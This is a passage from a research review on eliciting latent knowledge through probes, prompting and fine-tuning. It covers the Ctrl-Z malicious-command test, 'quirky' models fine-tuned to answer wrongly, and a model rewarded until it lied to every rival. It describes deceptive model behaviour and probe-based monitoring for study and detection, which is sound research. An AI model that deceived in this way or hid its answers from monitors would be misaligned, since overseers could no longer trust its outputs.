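| Ctrl-Z, 99% or 100% safe | AUROC of 0.75 or less | Probe trained on easy questions, 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B |
| Maths mixed with political opinions | Relative confidence on maths below 60% | None |

Surprisingly, a probe trained on the easy questions, which asked only which of two numbers was larger, could detect malicious commands. It did not need the Ctrl-Z training set, so the balance of that set could not affect it. But with Llama 3.1 8B the same method scored only 0.67, whereas CCS reached 0.75 on balanced data. Unsupervised methods did poorly on Ctrl-Z even when the data were balanced. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the project, attributes this partly to salient features such as length. Safe and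 malicious sequences had similar lengths, so a probe that followed length would learn almost nothing about safety.

The third test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and middling scores to the opinions. To measure this, the researchers calculated

relative confidence = ½Var(*G*) / [½Var(*G*) + ½Var(*P*) + ¼(*μ*_G − *μ*_P)²],

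where *G* is the set of scores on maths, *P* is the set of scores on political opinions, and *μ* is the average of each. Suppose that the maths scores are 1 for correct solutions and −1 for incorrect ones, in equal numbers. If every opinion scores 0, relative confidence is 100%. If half of the opinions score 1 and half −1, it is 50%. If every opinion scores 3, it is 18%, because the method has mostly separated politics from maths.

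All the methods scored below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths alone. CCS separated the two datasets from each other. Bootstrapped prompting classified the maths well but also classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. The ceilings had an advantage on this test, because the prompt's examples labelled opinions "indeterminate" and the probe was trained with a target of 0.5 for them. The supervised probe showed the desired pattern, so the model's activations did distinguish opinions from facts.

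The researchers tried two remedies. One was to combine 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that at least some would track the truth. They weighted the probes either by agreement with the rest of the ensemble or by performance on the easy questions. The other was to train a single probe on both the CCS loss for the hard task and correct labels for the easy one. These methods only sometimes did better than the existing ones. Ensembles of principal components avoided picking up political leaning on LIAR but not toxicity on Civil Comments. No method, new or existing, did well on all three tests.

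The study didn't test fine-tuning, so it can't rank all three approaches. The closest evidence for fine-tuning is an OpenAI experiment that wrote the supervisor's verdict into every question. Ordinary fine-tuning then recovered almost none of the gap. The verdict always matched the weak label, which makes this a harsher test than adding a professor's random opinion. Nobody seems to have tested a fine-tuned student with random opinions.

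### Reading an answer that the output hides

Probes can also find the right concept when the model's own answer is wrong. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In Bob's arithmetic, for example, a sum counted as correct if its first digit was one too high. They did this with eight base models and 12 datasets, which gave 96 fine-tuned models.

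The probes were trained only on Alice's prompts and then tested on Bob's. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the untruthful and truthful contexts. When trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it still recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

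Here a probe recovers answers that an ordinary prompt doesn't. Changing "Bob" to "Alice" would also work, but only for someone who knew that the name mattered. But as with the password-locked models, the hidden answers may have been unusually easy to recover, because the researchers had just trained each model to give them.

The unsupervised probes did worse when their training data included questions that nobody could label, even though being able to train on such questions should have been their main advantage. CCS and the first principal component each recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% and 36% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. Mixing prompt templates also hurt CCS on Mistral 7B, which went from recovering 67% of the gap to recovering none, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%.

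In the middle layers, probes trained on Alice's prompts usually tracked the truth on Bob's, but in later layers they sometimes tracked what the model was about to output. Alice's answers are always true, so the training data doesn't determine which of the two a probe will follow.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolated this ambiguity in a game. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for playing this way until it lied to every rival. A final-layer probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still encoded the truth.

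With allies, the true value and the answer the game requires are identical, so a probe fitted to one is also fitted to the other. Including rivals adds examples where the two differ. However, the second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two labels may not explain the whole improvement. Because the prompt states the secret, the probe may also have read a stored copy of it rather than anything like a belief.

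Probing an earlier layer helps only up to a point. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect from layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 they had an AUROC of about 0 on the same kind of statement with a "not" in it. The problem went away in the middle layers. For medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that negation and a switch to a different exam still broke truth probes, while a change of register mostly didn't.

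More varied training data can help a probe find a direction that generalizes. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using five kinds of truth, such as definitions, logic and facts about fictional worlds. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others. But their AUROC was only about 0.55 on cases where the model had changed its answer to agree with the user, and on prompts that asked it to be dishonest. A probe trained on all of these cases together did well on each of them, so a general direction existed, but training on the narrower datasets had not found it. The drawback for weak supervision is that this approach requires correct labels for the cases where labels are most likely to be wrong.

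### From easy cases to hard ones

Labelling only easy cases keeps the labels clean, but it creates another way for a method to learn the wrong thing, such as a rule that works only on easy questions. Hase and colleagues found little sign of this in 2024, when their three methods recovered 70–100% of the gap on hard questions, but these estimates are uncertain. For prompting, the estimates and their 95% intervals were 96% ± 10 points on school science, 97% ± 59 on college science and 72% ± 93 on multi-step trivia questions.

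One reason is that the gaps were small. These are the accuracies of Llama 2 70B when the training and test questions were both of mixed difficulty and the model answered without written reasoning:

| Method | School science | High-school and college science | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 85.9% | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Prompt with 8–10 examples | 91.8% | 56.8% | 70.0% |
| Linear probe, 160 examples | 89.5% | 53.0% | 68.8% |
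| LoRA, 160 examples | 89.5% | 52.8% | 66.4% |

Prompting did best on all three with far fewer examples. When the model wrote out its reasoning on the trivia questions, LoRA did better than prompting, 75.1% to 72.9%. Easy-to-hard recovery varied somewhat between methods, and the paper describes it as high across datasets, particularly for prompting and LoRA. The researchers also tried prompts with trivially simple questions in the right format. Accuracy on hard questions depended on how hard the examples were, so the examples did more than show the format.

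Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, dispute how far easy training carries. They measured difficulty by the answers of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing. The chance that a model of ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *β* correctly is

1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *β*)).

In one study, researchers sorted each of six benchmarks into ten levels and fine-tuned models on one level at a time. The models improved mainly on neighbouring levels and sometimes did worse on distant levels than they did without fine-tuning.

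The two studies define "hard" differently. Kordi and colleagues found that most human measures of difficulty, including school grade, correlated little with difficulty for models. Hase and colleagues' easy and hard sets may therefore have been about equally hard for a model, which would make the transfer look better. For weak supervision, however, human difficulty is more relevant, because it determines which questions people can label correctly.

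There are other reasons not to treat the newer study as a refutation. Its models, which had up to 14 billion parameters, were already instruction-tuned, so fine-tuning had less left to draw out. Some levels also had few questions. The school-science benchmark has 1,170 questions, or 117 per level, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of almost 4 percentage points. But the pattern was similar across seven models, which would be unlikely if it were only noise.

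The newer study tested only fine-tuning, but the training method may matter. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on simple problems improved performance on complex ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning carried over best. Probes have done fairly well on hard questions in the Alice and Bob tests and in one of the Ctrl-Z tests. The only study that ran prompting, probing and fine-tuning on the same hard questions found no large difference between them, although prompts and probes might be expected to carry over better because they leave the model's weights unchanged. Repeating that comparison on the ten difficulty levels would help show whether the methods differ.

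### Building a test

An experimenter can build all these challenges into one dataset with known answers:

1. Choose a competing feature that a weak supervisor might follow, such as a stated opinion, a confident tone or length. Train a probe on correct labels for the feature to check that the student represents it.
2. Make the feature independent of the right answer, with equal numbers of true and false items with and without it.
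3. Draw training sets with several class balances, such as 50%, 90%, 99% and 100% of one class, and use the same balanced test set for all of them.
4. Add items with no definite answer, written in the same format and on similar subjects, so that a method can't pick them out by style.
5. Run prompting, probing and fine-tuning on the same training sets, each with weak labels and with clean ones.
6. Report the results for each group of items separately, along with the confidence on unanswerable ones.

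Step 5 needs weak labels that follow the feature to different degrees at the same overall accuracy. Suppose that the feature is a professor's opinion, which is right half the time, and that the weak labels are always 70% accurate:

| Weak labels' agreement with the professor | Accuracy where the professor is right | Accuracy where the professor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 70% | 90% | 50% |
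| 80% (the maximum) | 100% | 40% |

If a method gets much worse from the first row to the last, it is learning the professor's opinion from the labels. If it follows the professor even in the first row, that opinion is already salient in the student, and better labels alone may not fix the problem.

Step 6 matters because an average can hide the problem. Here are two invented methods with the same accuracy on the balanced test:

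| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the professor is right | 95% | 74% |
| Accuracy where the professor is wrong | 45% | 66% |
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Agreement with the professor | 75% | 54% |

Method A's answers match the professor's opinion better than they match the truth. On an ordinary benchmark where the professor is right 90% of the time, A would score 90% and B 73%, so the method that found the wrong concept would score higher.

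When the test compares several prompts or models, refitting the probe for each one can create differences that don't come from the prompts or models themselves. Jayabahu tried different system prompts on Llama 3.1 8B without changing its weights. Under one prompt, a newly fitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 on conversations with rivals, while a probe fitted once on a reference prompt had 0.986. Both probes were perfect on conversations with allies. Reporting results from a fixed probe beside those from the refitted ones would reveal this problem, at least when the conditions use the same model.

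### Are such tests too artificial?

One objection is that nobody will deploy a classifier on maths problems mixed with political opinions, so failing such a test may not predict how a method performs in real use. Canavan and colleagues concede that this mixture is unrealistic and that it led some methods to separate the two sources. A constructed feature may also be far more prominent than anything in ordinary data. In the maths test, a professor's opinion reduced performance by over 10 points while a change of tense had almost no effect, so the result depends largely on which feature is chosen.

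The objection is weaker for LIAR and Civil Comments, where the competing features were already in the data. Even there, a failure needs to be checked against the ceiling, because an 8-billion-parameter model may not know whether a politician's claim is accurate, in which case no method could draw that knowledge out.

Realistic data can also have hidden faults. In Ctrl-Z, 58% of the safe sequences included at least one command written by a weaker model, and none of the malicious ones did. A method could therefore raise its score by recognising the weaker model's style without learning about malware. Such a shortcut is easier to rule out in a constructed dataset, where the experimenter controls each feature.

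A constructed test can show that a method follows a feature other than the truth when the two conflict, which is worth knowing before using the method on a task with no correct labels. The test can't estimate how often the method will fail in practice. The most useful competing features to test are those likely to occur in the task. For code review, for example, an experimenter could pair insecure programs with reassuring comments and secure programs with careless ones.
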